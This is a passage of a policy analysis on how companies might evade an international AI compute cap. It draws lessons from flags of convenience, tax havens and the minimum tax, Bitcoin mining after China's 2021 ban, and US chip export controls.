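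Other tankers fly false flags, claiming a nationality that no state has granted them. According to IMO, an owner may keep using a registration that has ended, or buy papers from a fraudulent company whose website looks like a government's. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) reports that IMO had identified 587 such ships by December 2026. In October 2026, the data company Kpler counted 354 ships at risk of using false flags, up from 157 eleven months earlier, according to FleetLeaks' *Maritime Risk Soars* (2026).

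Flying a false flag is legally riskier for a ship's owner than registering with a lax state. The ship is stateless, so no flag state can object when another government enforces its laws on board. European authorities used this to board and detain about 13 tankers in the first half of 2026, and the number of shadow vessels under false flags fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 by the end of June, according to FleetLeaks' *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results* (2026). These figures cover only the fleet that carries Russian oil, so they can fall while worldwide counts rise. Many of the falsely flagged ships elsewhere are linked to Iran.

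Much of the Russian trade continued under a different flag. Russia added 107 vessels to its own register between January 2025 and June 2026, according to *Russian flag refuge* (2026), a study by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA). By September, Russian-flagged ships were carrying 36% of the oil that the shadow fleet delivered, and Russian warships had begun to escort tankers past the European states that board them, as FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026) describes. Sanctioned tankers still carried 67% of Russia's seaborne crude that month. The boardings made false flags less attractive, but they also pushed ships toward the flag of a state whose navy could escort them. A compute cap would face a comparable problem if the main country outside it were a major power rather than a small state that sanctions could persuade.

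### A flag compared with a data center

A ship registry sells a nationality that the ship keeps wherever it sails. Some routes around a compute cap rely on similar legal labels, such as the country where a shell company is registered or where a parent company has its headquarters. Governments trying to close those routes could face the same problem they had with the "genuine link" requirement for ships, where they failed for decades to agree on which label should count.

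Moving a large cluster to another country takes more than the paperwork that changes a ship's flag. The host country also has far more control over a data center than a flag state has over a ship. A ship registered in Liberia may never go there, but a government can send police into a data center on its territory or cut off its electricity. If a compute haven lets a forbidden training run continue, its government probably does not want to stop it.

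This immobility also rules out the remedy that worked for ships. Inspectors can check an ordinary merchant ship at every port call, but a data center in a non-party never enters a party's territory. The parties can act only on what crosses their borders, chiefly the chips sent to the data center and the AI services it provides. The closest equivalent to the port rule would be to apply the cap's requirements to AI models from non-parties when a company offers them in a party's market. A developer could avoid that check by serving only customers elsewhere, as the shadow fleet does.

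Data centers in orbit would resemble ships more closely. They would run on sunlight, so no host country could cut their power. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty (1967), the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate up to a million satellites as orbital data centers. If the United States registered them, a cap that counted computing power by registration would count theirs toward the US total. Another company might look for a laxer registry, but it would have less choice than a shipowner. Under the Registration Convention (1975), only a launching state can register a satellite, meaning a state that launches it, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. Few countries could launch thousands of satellites, so parties that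 controlled most of the world's rockets could inspect the hardware at the launch site.

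## Bank deposits and companies in tax havens

Savers who hide money from their tax authorities break the law and depend on secrecy, unlike shipowners, who register vessels in Liberia openly. Multinational companies that report their profits in low-tax countries mostly stay within the law and disclose what they do. Governments have therefore responded to hidden savings by demanding information about account holders, and to profit shifting by changing which country may tax the profits. A company that wanted to escape a compute cap could likewise conceal that it owns a cluster abroad, or openly reorganize so that a foreign company owns the cluster.

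### How shell companies hide an owner

French banks report their customers' investment income to the French tax authorities, so the customers can hardly evade tax on it. For decades, Swiss banks did not report their French customers' income to France. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) cites an estimate that households kept about 8% of their financial wealth, some $6 trillion, in tax havens in 2008.

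A saver can add a second layer of secrecy with shell companies. Suppose someone in France forms a company in Panama, the Panamanian company forms another in the British Virgin Islands, and that company opens an account at a Swiss bank. The French saver is the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately controls and profits from the money, but the account is in the name of the British Virgin Islands company. That company's papers may list only a hired director and the Panamanian company as shareholder. To identify the saver, a French investigator needs information from the British Virgin Islands and then from Panama, and can go no further if either government refuses. The saver can easily add more companies to the chain, since both places let people create one in minutes.

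International banking statistics record the immediate owner of a deposit, so they would assign this one to the British Virgin Islands. In the first half of 2011, they assigned about $550 billion, almost a quarter of all deposits in tax havens, to owners in other havens. Johannesen and Zucman take this as a sign of how common such companies were. The EU taxed interest that European residents earned in cooperating havens, but the tax did not apply to accounts held through these companies, because a company in Panama is not a European resident.

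The investigator can bypass the chain by going to the bank. Anti-money-laundering rules require banks to know who ultimately owns the assets they manage, and Switzerland has to give France this information if a treaty entitles France to it. The accuracy of the information depends on what the client told the bank. Many rules also count someone as an owner only above a threshold of 25% of the shares, so five partners with 20% each may not be identified. An agreement on compute could give data center operators the same duty to identify whoever owns the chips they house, but an operator in a country outside the agreement would not have to answer the investigator's questions.

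### Treaties that moved deposits elsewhere

In April 2009 the G20 group of large economies threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to exchange bank information. Within days every haven had promised to comply, and by the end of the year havens had signed more than 300 treaties. Almost a third were with other havens. These counted toward the 12 but did nothing for the countries that were losing revenue.

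The treaties were also weak because a government could request information only about a specific taxpayer, and only if it already had a well-documented suspicion. The United States made 894 requests under its tax treaties from 2006 to 2010, while one Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

Even so, some savers were alarmed. After France and Switzerland agreed to exchange information, someone secretly taped one of France's richest people discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million, with a wealth manager. The manager suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France. The money went back to France only after the tapes became public.

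Johannesen and Zucman tested whether other savers did the same. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, gave them confidential data on how much the residents of each country had deposited in each of 13 havens, quarter by quarter from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. They estimated this equation:

log(deposits) = constant + β × treaty + country-pair effect + quarter effect + error

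The treaty term is 1 if the saver's country and the haven have a treaty in that quarter, and 0 otherwise. The country-pair effect controls for factors that stay constant between two countries, such as distance or a common language. The quarter effect controls for worldwide events such as the financial crisis. The coefficient β is the change in deposits after a treaty, compared with pairs of countries that had none.

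A treaty reduced deposits from countries that were not havens themselves by about 11% (β ≈ −0.116, and e^−0.116 ≈ 0.89). Some of these deposits belonged to multinational companies, which had no reason to react to a treaty. If tax evaders owned half of the deposits, as the researchers assume, their deposits fell by about 22%, and most of the hidden money stayed where it was.

The money that did leave seems to have gone mostly to other havens. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by 1.2% in every haven that had no treaty with it, but not in havens that had one. Total deposits in havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Cyprus signed two treaties that met the OECD's standard and its deposits grew by 60%, while Guernsey signed 19 and its deposits fell by 15%.

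Deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not react to the treaties, so a general decline in the more cooperative havens is unlikely to explain the result. The evidence that savers moved deposits between havens is weaker than the evidence that they reacted at all. The researchers could no longer detect this shift when they allowed for separate yearly changes in every saver's country and every haven. Their data also did not cover shares and bonds, which made up about three-quarters of what foreigners held in Switzerland.

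The shell companies protected savers less than one might expect. If French residents owned a tenth of the Swiss deposits registered in other havens, a treaty between France and Switzerland reduced their deposits there by about 45%, a much larger drop than in accounts held in savers' own names. The estimate is rough because the data do not identify the real owners.

### Automatic reporting

In 2014 governments announced the Common Reporting Standard, under which tax authorities send one another information about foreigners' accounts without waiting for a request. It created about 4,000 links between pairs of countries. In the short term it reduced foreign deposits in tax havens by 11.5%, according to *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020).

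The United States did not join and became an attractive place for deposits, so the refuge was a major power, as with Russia's ship register. Casi and colleagues estimate that haven deposits fell by about $45 billion while foreign deposits in the United States rose by about $55 billion. The similar size of the two changes suggests that money moved from the havens to the United States, but does not prove it.

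Later evidence from Denmark is more encouraging. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that automatic exchange closed about 70% of the offshore tax gap, the tax that residents fail to pay on wealth abroad. The largest part of this came from people bringing money home. Danes could presumably have moved it to the United States instead, so a large gap in a system does not mean that everyone will use it. *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange*, from the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation, cautions that other countries may benefit less, particularly developing countries that struggle to process the reports. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (EU Tax Observatory, 2026) reviews evidence from the standard's first decade and also finds much less scope for evasion, though some shortcomings remain.

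Unlike the 2009 treaties, automatic exchange required no prior suspicion, and it covered far more pairs of countries. These studies do not separate the effects of these two differences.

### Why the last haven costs the most to close

Havens compete for customers, so each one that closes leaves more business for the rest. *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2010) models how this affects the price of closing them. In the model, a high-tax country can pay two havens to shut down. The country then sets its tax, any haven still open sets its fee, and investors choose where to put their money.

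In an example with invented figures, investors have $1,000 billion. They would never move $600 billion of it abroad. Perhaps because of language or law, they would move $100 billion only to haven A and another $100 billion only to haven B. They would put the remaining $200 billion wherever it costs least. The country can charge a tax of at most 1% a year.

When both havens are open, each can expect to earn $1 billion. A haven can earn that much by charging the full 1% on its loyal customers' $100 billion, and competition for the other $200 billion keeps its expected profit from going higher. If A closes, B can charge 1% on both its own $100 billion and the $200 billion, so its profit rises to $3 billion.

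Suppose the country offers to pay the two havens only if both close. Neither can be the last one open, so each should accept $1 billion, for a total of $2 billion. If the country instead approaches them one after the other, A accepts $1 billion but B then wants $3 billion, for a total of $4 billion.

The difference can decide whether closing the havens is worthwhile. With both closed, the country collects an extra $4 billion in tax. If a dollar of public revenue is worth $1.50 to the country, because raising money in other ways harms the economy, that tax is worth $6 billion. Its investors pay the $4 billion in tax instead of $2 billion in fees, so the net benefit is $4 billion. Compensation also comes out of public revenue, so the most the country should pay is $4 billion ÷ 1.5, or about $2.7 billion. That is enough for the joint offer but too little for separate ones. Closing only A would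 be worse than doing nothing, because the extra tax would just cover the compensation and investors would pay $2 billion more than before.

The result depends on some investors being willing to switch havens. If every investor were loyal to one haven, closing A would not help B, and both methods would cost the same. The joint offer also works only if the havens believe that the country will pay neither of them when one refuses. Even then, both might refuse because each expects the other to, though a small reward for accepting alone would solve this.

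Elsayyad and Konrad assume payments mainly to keep the model simple, whereas the G20 used threats. A cheap and credible threat could make the last haven much less expensive to close. The model also assumes a fixed number of havens. If new ones can open easily, the last remaining haven cannot charge as much, but closing all the existing havens together no longer solves the problem. Johannesen and Zucman favor a comprehensive agreement for a similar reason, although their data cover where deposits went and not what the remaining havens charged.

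### Who collects the tax when a haven does not

A multinational can shift profits without moving a factory. For example, its subsidiary in a low-tax country might own the group's patents and charge the other subsidiaries for using them, which lowers their taxable profits. In 2021 more than 135 countries and territories joined a plan to limit this. Its main rule is a 15% minimum tax on multinationals with annual revenue above €750 million. Under the OECD's *Global Anti-Base Erosion Model Rules (Pillar Two)*, governments calculate a group's tax rate separately for each country where it operates and charge a top-up tax if the rate is below 15%. Countries that joined the plan do not have to adopt the tax, but they accept that others may apply it.

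Suppose a group earns €100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5%. It pays €5 million there, so the top-up is €10 million. The haven has the first right to collect this through a local top-up tax. If it does not, the ultimate parent's home state may collect it. If that state has no rule for doing so, other states where the group operates may share it. The accounting firm RSM gives the same order. The example leaves out an allowance for wages and physical assets in the haven, which would reduce the top-up.

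| States that apply the rules | Haven collects | Parent's state collects | Other states collect | Group pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €5 million | 0 | 0 | €5 million |
| All, including the haven | €15 million | 0 | 0 | €15 million |
| All except the haven | €5 million | €10 million | 0 | €15 million |
| Only the other states where the group operates | €5 million | 0 | €10 million | €15 million |

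Once enough other states apply the rules, a haven that stays out saves the group no money and lets other governments collect €10 million that it could have collected itself. This gives the haven a reason to join, but the tax works without its consent, just as port inspection works without the flag state's.

The early results fit this reasoning. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) quotes Financial Times reporting that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda all expect large gains in revenue, and that Guernsey's treasury chief says fewer than 10% of multinationals are leaving. The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that Ireland expects €5 billion from the top-up tax next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term. But companies may be waiting to see how the rules settle before they move, and higher revenue in havens does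 not show that less profit is going there.

### The exemption for American groups

In January 2026 the countries behind the minimum tax exempted groups headquartered in the United States from top-up taxes by the parent's state and by other states. The exemption carried out a political agreement the G7 reached in June 2025, on the grounds that US law already taxes these groups' domestic and foreign profits robustly enough, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Other countries can apply for the same treatment, but only the United States had it when the package came out, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026).

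American groups must still pay a local top-up tax wherever one exists. If the haven in the example has none, no other state can use the minimum-tax rules to collect the missing €10 million from an American group. The United States may collect some of it under its own law. But the conditions for the exemption, set out in the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), are based on the tax rate on a group's foreign profits as a whole. An American group that pays 5% on €100 million in one country and 25% on €100 million in another has an average rate of 15%, so it may owe little more, while a group from elsewhere would still owe the top-up for the first country.

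Havens therefore again have some reason to stay out. A haven cannot waive its top-up tax for American groups alone, because other countries recognize a local top-up tax only if it applies to all groups. If it dropped the tax to attract American groups, it would also lose the revenue from other groups, which other governments would collect instead. Dropping the tax is most tempting for havens whose business is mostly American. The OECD package promises a review by 2029 of whether profits are building up in low-tax countries without a local top-up tax.

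A similar exemption would do far more damage to a compute cap that counted by owner, since American companies own most of the world's AI compute.

### Moving the headquarters

A company can also change its nationality. In a corporate inversion, a company becomes the subsidiary of a new or existing parent abroad, though its managers, staff and most of its shareholders often stay where they were. When the American medical device maker Medtronic bought Covidien in 2015, the combined group put its legal headquarters in Ireland and kept its operational headquarters in Minnesota. If the agreement counted computing power by the owner's nationality, a company could lawfully and openly avoid the cap by inverting into a country outside the agreement.

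US tax law has looked through some inversions since 2004. Section 7874 of the Internal Revenue Code asks how much of the new foreign parent belongs to the old company's shareholders because of their former shares:

- At 80% or more, the United States treats the new parent as an American company.
- From 60% to just under 80%, it accepts the parent as foreign but limits the tax benefits.
- Below 60%, the section does not apply.

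These rules generally exempt a group that has at least a quarter of its staff, assets and income in the new parent's country. Medtronic's shareholders received about 70% of the combined company, so its new parent counted as foreign. In 2016 the US Treasury tightened the ownership calculation by ignoring some shares that a foreign partner had issued to buy other American companies. Within days, Pfizer abandoned its $160 billion merger with Allergan, which was based in Ireland.

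A compute agreement could borrow the 80% test, which would stop a company from just creating a new foreign parent for itself. The test would not stop a merger with a foreign partner of similar size, or cover a developer that set up its parent in a non-party from the start. Some countries also look at where a company's managers work. Britain, for instance, generally taxes a foreign-registered company as British if its directors run it from Britain. An AI developer would find this test harder to avoid, since it would have to move its leadership as well as its registration.

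Even if an ordinary group moves its parent company to a state without the minimum tax rules, the other states where it operates can still collect the top-up tax. The American exemption weakens this defense and gives groups a reason to move their headquarters to the United States. The 2029 review will also look for such moves, known as inversions.

### Applying the tax rules to compute

A data center is easier to see than a bank account and much harder to move, so how quickly savers reacted is a poor guide to how quickly companies would relocate installed chips. It is a better guide for clusters not yet built, because companies can choose the site and the owner before any chips arrive.

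An agreement that let governments request information only about clusters they already suspected would probably have the same weakness as the 2009 treaties. Regular reports from data center operators and chip sellers, naming each cluster's beneficial owner, would be more useful. The parties would also do better to bring likely host countries in together than one by one, because the last country left outside could charge developers a high price to host their clusters.

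The minimum tax would be harder to copy, because a government can collect missing tax years later but cannot undo a training run. If the cap gave each company a total allowance, a party could subtract the company's chips abroad from its allowance at home. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents in a non-party would then have to switch off as many at home, and would gain nothing from the move. This would not work against a developer with few chips at home. It would also not work under a cap on single training runs, because reducing the compute a company uses for other models would not make a forbidden run any smaller.

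The host country's incentives also differ. Guernsey can collect the top-up tax and keep most of its companies, but a country that enforces a compute cap turns away a customer and receives no comparable revenue. The parties to the agreement would therefore have to offer it something else in return.

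## Bitcoin mining after China's 2021 ban

Unlike savers who use tax havens, Bitcoin miners who wanted to escape China's 2021 ban had to ship machines and find new power supplies, as an AI developer would. The ban is therefore the clearest natural experiment in what happens when one government forbids industrial computing and others still allow it.

Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle. The winner of each round adds a batch of transactions to the currency's public ledger and receives new coins. Miners can solve the puzzle only by guessing, so they fill racks with specialized chips that do nothing else, and their chance of winning depends on their hashrate, the number of guesses per second. Anyone can buy the same chips, so the miners who pay least for electricity make the most money.

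China had long been the largest Bitcoin-mining country. In May 2021 its government announced a crackdown, which closed mines in June, and in September it imposed a blanket ban. The government cited threats to financial stability and energy conservation, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*.

### How quickly mining recovered

The whole network's hashrate fell to 57 exahashes per second (EH/s, or 10^18 guesses per second) on June 27, 2021. By December 21 it was 194 EH/s, almost back to its level before the ban, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

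Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* why a ban in one country tends to move mining without reducing it. The network pays out about the same number of coins however many machines compete. If half of them shut down, the others each earn twice as many coins once the network adjusts the mining difficulty. The higher earnings encourage owners to move the idle machines to places that still allow mining. The machines are easy to ship, and a mine needs few staff and sometimes no grid connection.

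The Cambridge Centre also estimated each country's share of the hashrate. *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reported that China's share had already fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, so other countries were gaining share before the ban. The second column of the table gives hypothetical shares, calculated as if every Chinese machine had stopped and nobody elsewhere had added any.

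| | April 2021 | April 2021, leaving out China | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46.0% | 0% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 31.1% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 15.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 12.6% | 11.2% | 4.7% |

Most of the apparent American and Kazakh gains in share by August therefore came from the fall in the global total. Hashrate is a better measure than share of how much mining moved. US mines had 26 EH/s in June, 43 in August and 71 in January. Some of that growth would have happened without the ban, since US hashrate had already risen by two-thirds in the first half of the year, and the figures do not separate machines shipped from China from new ones.

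Russia has plenty of energy and a border with China, but its hashrate fell by a third between August and January. The Cambridge Centre suggests that miners were wary because Russia's central bank was lobbying to outlaw the industry.

### Locating miners by internet address

Most miners join pools, which combine many miners' machines and share out the rewards. A pool's operators can see the internet address of each miner that connects. For the Cambridge map, a few pools used these addresses to work out how much of their hashrate came from each country, and sent only the totals to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The Centre assumed that the rest of the network had the same split between countries. The pools covered 32% to 38% of the world's hashrate, and most of them had started in China.

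A miner can defeat this method with a virtual private network, which replaces the miner's IP address with that of a server elsewhere. In August 2021 the map placed 4.7% of the world's mining in Ireland, according to Blockworks' *China’s Global Bitcoin Hash Power Slips to 0%, Here’s Why*, but the Cambridge Centre knows of no meaningful mining there.

The figures for China fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 30 EH/s in September, or 22% of the world total. Nobody could have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge Centre thinks many Chinese miners probably never stopped, but hid behind foreign servers at first and switched to Chinese ones as they grew more confident. They had a reason to switch, because a distant server slows the connection, and a miner whose solution arrives late can lose the reward.

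This makes the exodus look smaller. By the map's figures, the world's hashrate grew by about 67 EH/s between August and January, and China accounted for about 40 EH/s of that. If many of those machines had been running in China all along, the August shares of other countries were too high. The Cambridge Centre considers the distortion moderate in normal times and worst after a sudden shock such as a ban. Parties to a cap that counted computing power by location would face the same problem if they relied on internet addresses, since the figures would be least reliable just after the cap took effect.

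### The mines that stayed in China

Cambridge's map ends in January 2022. Later estimates come from Hashrate Index, a data service run by Luxor, which sells equipment and services to miners. Hashrate Index uses pool data, machine sales and the software that runs the machines (*Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026), so its figures do not continue the Cambridge series exactly.

Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China at 14.1% of the world's hashrate in late 2025, or about 145 EH/s, behind only the United States and Russia. ForkLog's *Bitcoin Hashrate Declines by Nearly 6% Over the Quarter* (2026) gives China's share as 11.7% in the first update of 2026 and 12% in the second. The latest estimate, in Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026), is 12.2%, or about 115 EH/s. That is nearly as much as the whole world's hashrate in August 2021, although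 newer machines need less power for the same number of guesses.

Covert miners have relied on small, scattered sites and on electricity from outside the public grid. More recently they have also taken advantage of a boom in data center construction in provinces with cheap power. Enforcement may have had some effect. China's hashrate fell by about 20 EH/s around the end of 2025, while the network's grew slightly. Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reported rumors of police raids in Xinjiang, which are consistent with that drop. In the first half of 2026, China lost about 8% of its hashrate and the network lost 12%, mostly because the price of bitcoin had fallen. Philpot credits enforcement for China's later decline too, but it needs no explanation beyond the one for the whole network.

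Five years after the ban, China still hosts about an eighth of the world's Bitcoin mining, even though it has a powerful police force and controls its electricity companies.

### Kazakhstan turns against its guests

In 2020, the year before China's ban, Kazakhstan's President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev called for $1.2 billion of investment in crypto infrastructure within five years, according to *It's a mess* (2022). When China announced the ban, trucks full of mining machines began crossing the border into Kazakhstan. In *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan*, Estecahandy (2023) interviewed a manager whose company had just built a 180-megawatt site, the country's largest. He was getting dozens of calls a day from owners in China who wanted somewhere to plug in their machines.

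Electricity consumption rose by 8% in 2021, compared with 1% or 2% in earlier years, and demand was 1,500 megawatts higher than the year before. The south suffered most, because it generates less power than the north and the lines between them could not carry enough. The grid operator, KEGOC, blamed more than 1,000 megawatts of mining demand and a rise in breakdowns at power plants, according to the news site Forkast. A miners' association complained that the government was using miners to cover up deeper problems with the grid. Both explanations are plausible, since the grid was old and the new load arrived within months.

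The government also earned little from its guests. "We practically do not see financial returns," Tokayev said in November 2021, as Fortune (2021) reported. Officials estimated that illegal mines might be using up to twice as much electricity as registered ones. The restrictions came quickly:

- In October 2021 the government announced that it would cut off miners' power.
- On January 1, 2022, it began to tax registered miners one tenge (about 0.2 US cents) per kilowatt-hour.
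- On January 24 KEGOC canceled all planned supply to miners until the end of the month, according to CoinDesk's *Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January* (2022).
- On January 25 a blackout hit southern Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan for about 12 hours.
- By mid-March the authorities had announced the closure of 106 mines, 51 of them by force.

Domestic politics also played a part. Some of the mines belonged to relatives and allies of the former president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, whose network Tokayev was dismantling.

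Following the rules did not always protect miners. One owner of small mines told Estecahandy that police closed her site after she declared it and paid the required taxes, while undeclared mines she knew of kept running. She said an officer laughed and told her she should not have declared it. A register of AI clusters would have the same weakness if it mainly exposed honest operators to taxes and closure.

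Kazakhstan's association of legal mining operators said they had moved about 30% of their equipment out of the country, according to Data Center Dynamics. Kazakhstan's hashrate fell from a peak of 27 EH/s in October 2021 to about 15 EH/s in mid-2026, while the world total grew several times over.

Kazakhstan now wants miners back on better terms. Under rules in force since July 2026, a miner with at least 150 megawatts at a single address can buy electricity at capped prices if it gives part of its coins to a state reserve (Kemelova, *Kazakhstan Turns to Strategic Mining to Boost Crypto Reserves*, 2026). The government is also letting miners generate their own power from surplus gas at oil fields, according to Euronews' *Kazakhstan wants crypto miners to use power generated by excess oil field* (2026). It seems to have objected to mines that drained the public grid and paid little for the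 electricity. It might let an AI developer stay much longer if the developer had its own power plant and made a generous offer.

### How far AI training resembles mining

Each mining machine works alone and exchanges very little data with its pool. If the power fails, the owner loses only the coins the machine would have earned during the outage. Miners can therefore use remote sites with slow connections and switch off at short notice, which a Luxor executive quoted by Philpot says AI capacity cannot yet do. The chips in a frontier training run exchange results constantly over fast links. An outage can idle the whole cluster until engineers restart the run from a saved copy, so Kazakhstan's grid in late 2021 would have suited such a cluster poorly.

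AI chips also cost far more than mining machines. A mining machine typically costs a few thousand dollars, and traders in Kazakhstan sold used ones through Telegram channels. The 180-megawatt site could have powered about 180,000 H100s, which would have cost $5.6 billion at 2025 prices. A tax of one tenge per kilowatt-hour would have added only about $3 million a year to the electricity bill, too little to drive such a cluster away. The risk of a power cut or a police raid would matter far more. Estecahandy found that even miners had come to care as much about political stability as about cheap electricity, and a developer with billions of dollars of chips in one building should care about stability even more.

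Whether a small site could hold enough AI chips to break a cap depends on how strict the cap is. Estecahandy met a student who had been to a party in a three-bedroom flat where mining machines were running in two of the rooms. A flat could not hold the 260 H100s needed to break the strictest proposed cap in three months, but a small mine could, so China's covert mines suggest that this cap could be broken in secret. Breaking the loosest caps in the same time would take more power than Kazakhstan's largest mine used, and small hidden mines don't show that a cluster of that size could be hidden.

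AI chips are in one respect easier to place abroad than Bitcoin chips. They have other uses, so a host country could fill a data center with ordinary customers before or after a forbidden training run. Ju, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments*, compared Bitcoin after the ban with Ethereum, another currency, whose miners then used general-purpose graphics chips. They measured how evenly the work of adding to each ledger was spread among participants. Relative to Ethereum, Bitcoin's score fell from about 3.7 bits to 3.5, roughly the difference between 13 equal participants and 11, and took more than six months to recover. They attribute this to Bitcoin chips being useless for anything but mining, whereas owners of graphics chips can sell them or put them to other work. The score measures who did the mining, not where, so it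 is only indirect evidence about relocation.

The relocation figures probably overstate how much computing would escape a broad agreement. China acted alone, and the United States, which any serious compute cap would have to include, gained the most mining. The other host countries could still support a few large clusters, since Kazakhstan found enough power for far more than one such cluster within a year, though this caused some hardship for its citizens.

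China's ban also stopped mining but did not keep the machines in the country. A compute cap that did the same would leave companies with idle chips and a reason to ship them to a country outside the agreement. Controls on chip sales would reduce that risk, and more so over time. Ibañez and colleagues estimate that a mining machine lasts two to five years, so where new machines go soon matters more than where the old ones went. AI chips also need replacing as better ones appear.

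The parties to a cap could not count on a host country to stop hosting a cluster in time. About eight months passed between China's announcement and the week when Kazakhstan cut off its miners. A developer with 180,000 H100s running at half their rated speed would need about 130 days to pass 10^27 FLOP. Cutting the power to a mine ends its income, but a developer that has finished its training run can take the model elsewhere.

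## US chip controls and Chinese computing abroad

China banned cryptocurrency mining at home but let miners move their machines abroad. The United States, by contrast, has tried since 2022 to keep Chinese companies from using American AI chips in other countries as well as in China. Its rules are one country's export controls, not a treaty cap, and no other state has accepted them as binding.

American officials have had to decide which clusters outside China count as Chinese, and they have changed their answer several times. They have also encountered each of the ways to get around a cap. Chinese companies rent clusters in third countries. Investigators in two countries are examining a cloud company whose ownership is in dispute. The latest rule adds together the compute of connected sites, because a customer could otherwise stay under the limit at each one.

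### How the counting rule changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a license and can deny one. The table shows the tests it has written for sales of advanced AI chips.

| Date of rule | A sale needs a license if | Attribution basis | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | the chips are going to China | Location | In force |
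| October 2023 | the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China | Owner | In force |
| January 2025 | the chips are going to any country, with national allowances | Location, with exceptions by owner | Never enforced, now rescinded |
| September 2025 | companies on a US blacklist own at least half of the buyer | Owner | Suspended until November 9, 2026; in force since then unless BIS extended the suspension |
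| November 2026 | the chips will serve Chinese customers above a threshold | User | In force since November 19 |

This section uses "China" as shorthand, but the headquarters test and the November 2026 rule cover Macau and every country under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. The known disputes over clusters abroad mostly concern Chinese companies.

The first controls stopped American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) describes. These controls depended on the chips' destination, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. A Chinese company could therefore still buy the same chips for a subsidiary's data center in Singapore or Malaysia.

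BIS closed that route a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 17, 2023, an exporter has also needed a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of the listed countries, wherever the buyer itself operates. BIS's choice of headquarters over place of registration matters because large Chinese groups often register abroad. Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, is registered in the Cayman Islands and headquartered in Shenzhen, so a test based on registration would have missed it.

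In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration announced a far broader system, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a license for advanced chips sent anywhere in the world, and for the weights of unreleased models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.) BIS also gave countries allowances of total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's power. TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers:

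989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

No proposal for an international cap has set national limits, so these allowances are evidence of how a government would count compute toward a country. BIS explained the method in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Chips licensed to an ordinary company counted toward the host country's allowance. If the company passed a security review and gained trusted status, it got its own allowance in that country, and its chips no longer counted toward the country's allowance.

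Suppose, for illustration, that a country had an allowance of 100 million TPP. If a company without trusted status obtained licenses for 30 million, everyone else there could import only 70 million. If the company had trusted status, the others could still import the full 100 million, and the country could end up with 130 million, more than its nominal limit. That suited the United States, which cared more about who controlled the chips than about how many a country had. Under a cap meant to limit the total, the same exception would let trusted companies build without using up any country's quota.

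The Diffusion Rule's system was never tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule also cast doubt on the older headquarters test, because the rule had rewritten some of the same provisions. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that the 2023 test still applied, including to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). For about a year before that, a seller could have argued that sales to a Chinese group's subsidiary in Malaysia needed no license. A treaty that replaced one basis for attribution with another could create the same kind of gap, unless the old basis stayed in force until the new one worked.

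### Companies that listed firms half own

BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods. A listed company can try to avoid the restriction by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. On September 30, 2025, BIS extended the restriction to any company in which listed organizations hold at least 50%, directly or through other companies. It adds their stakes together, so a joint venture in which one listed company holds 30% and another holds 20% is covered.

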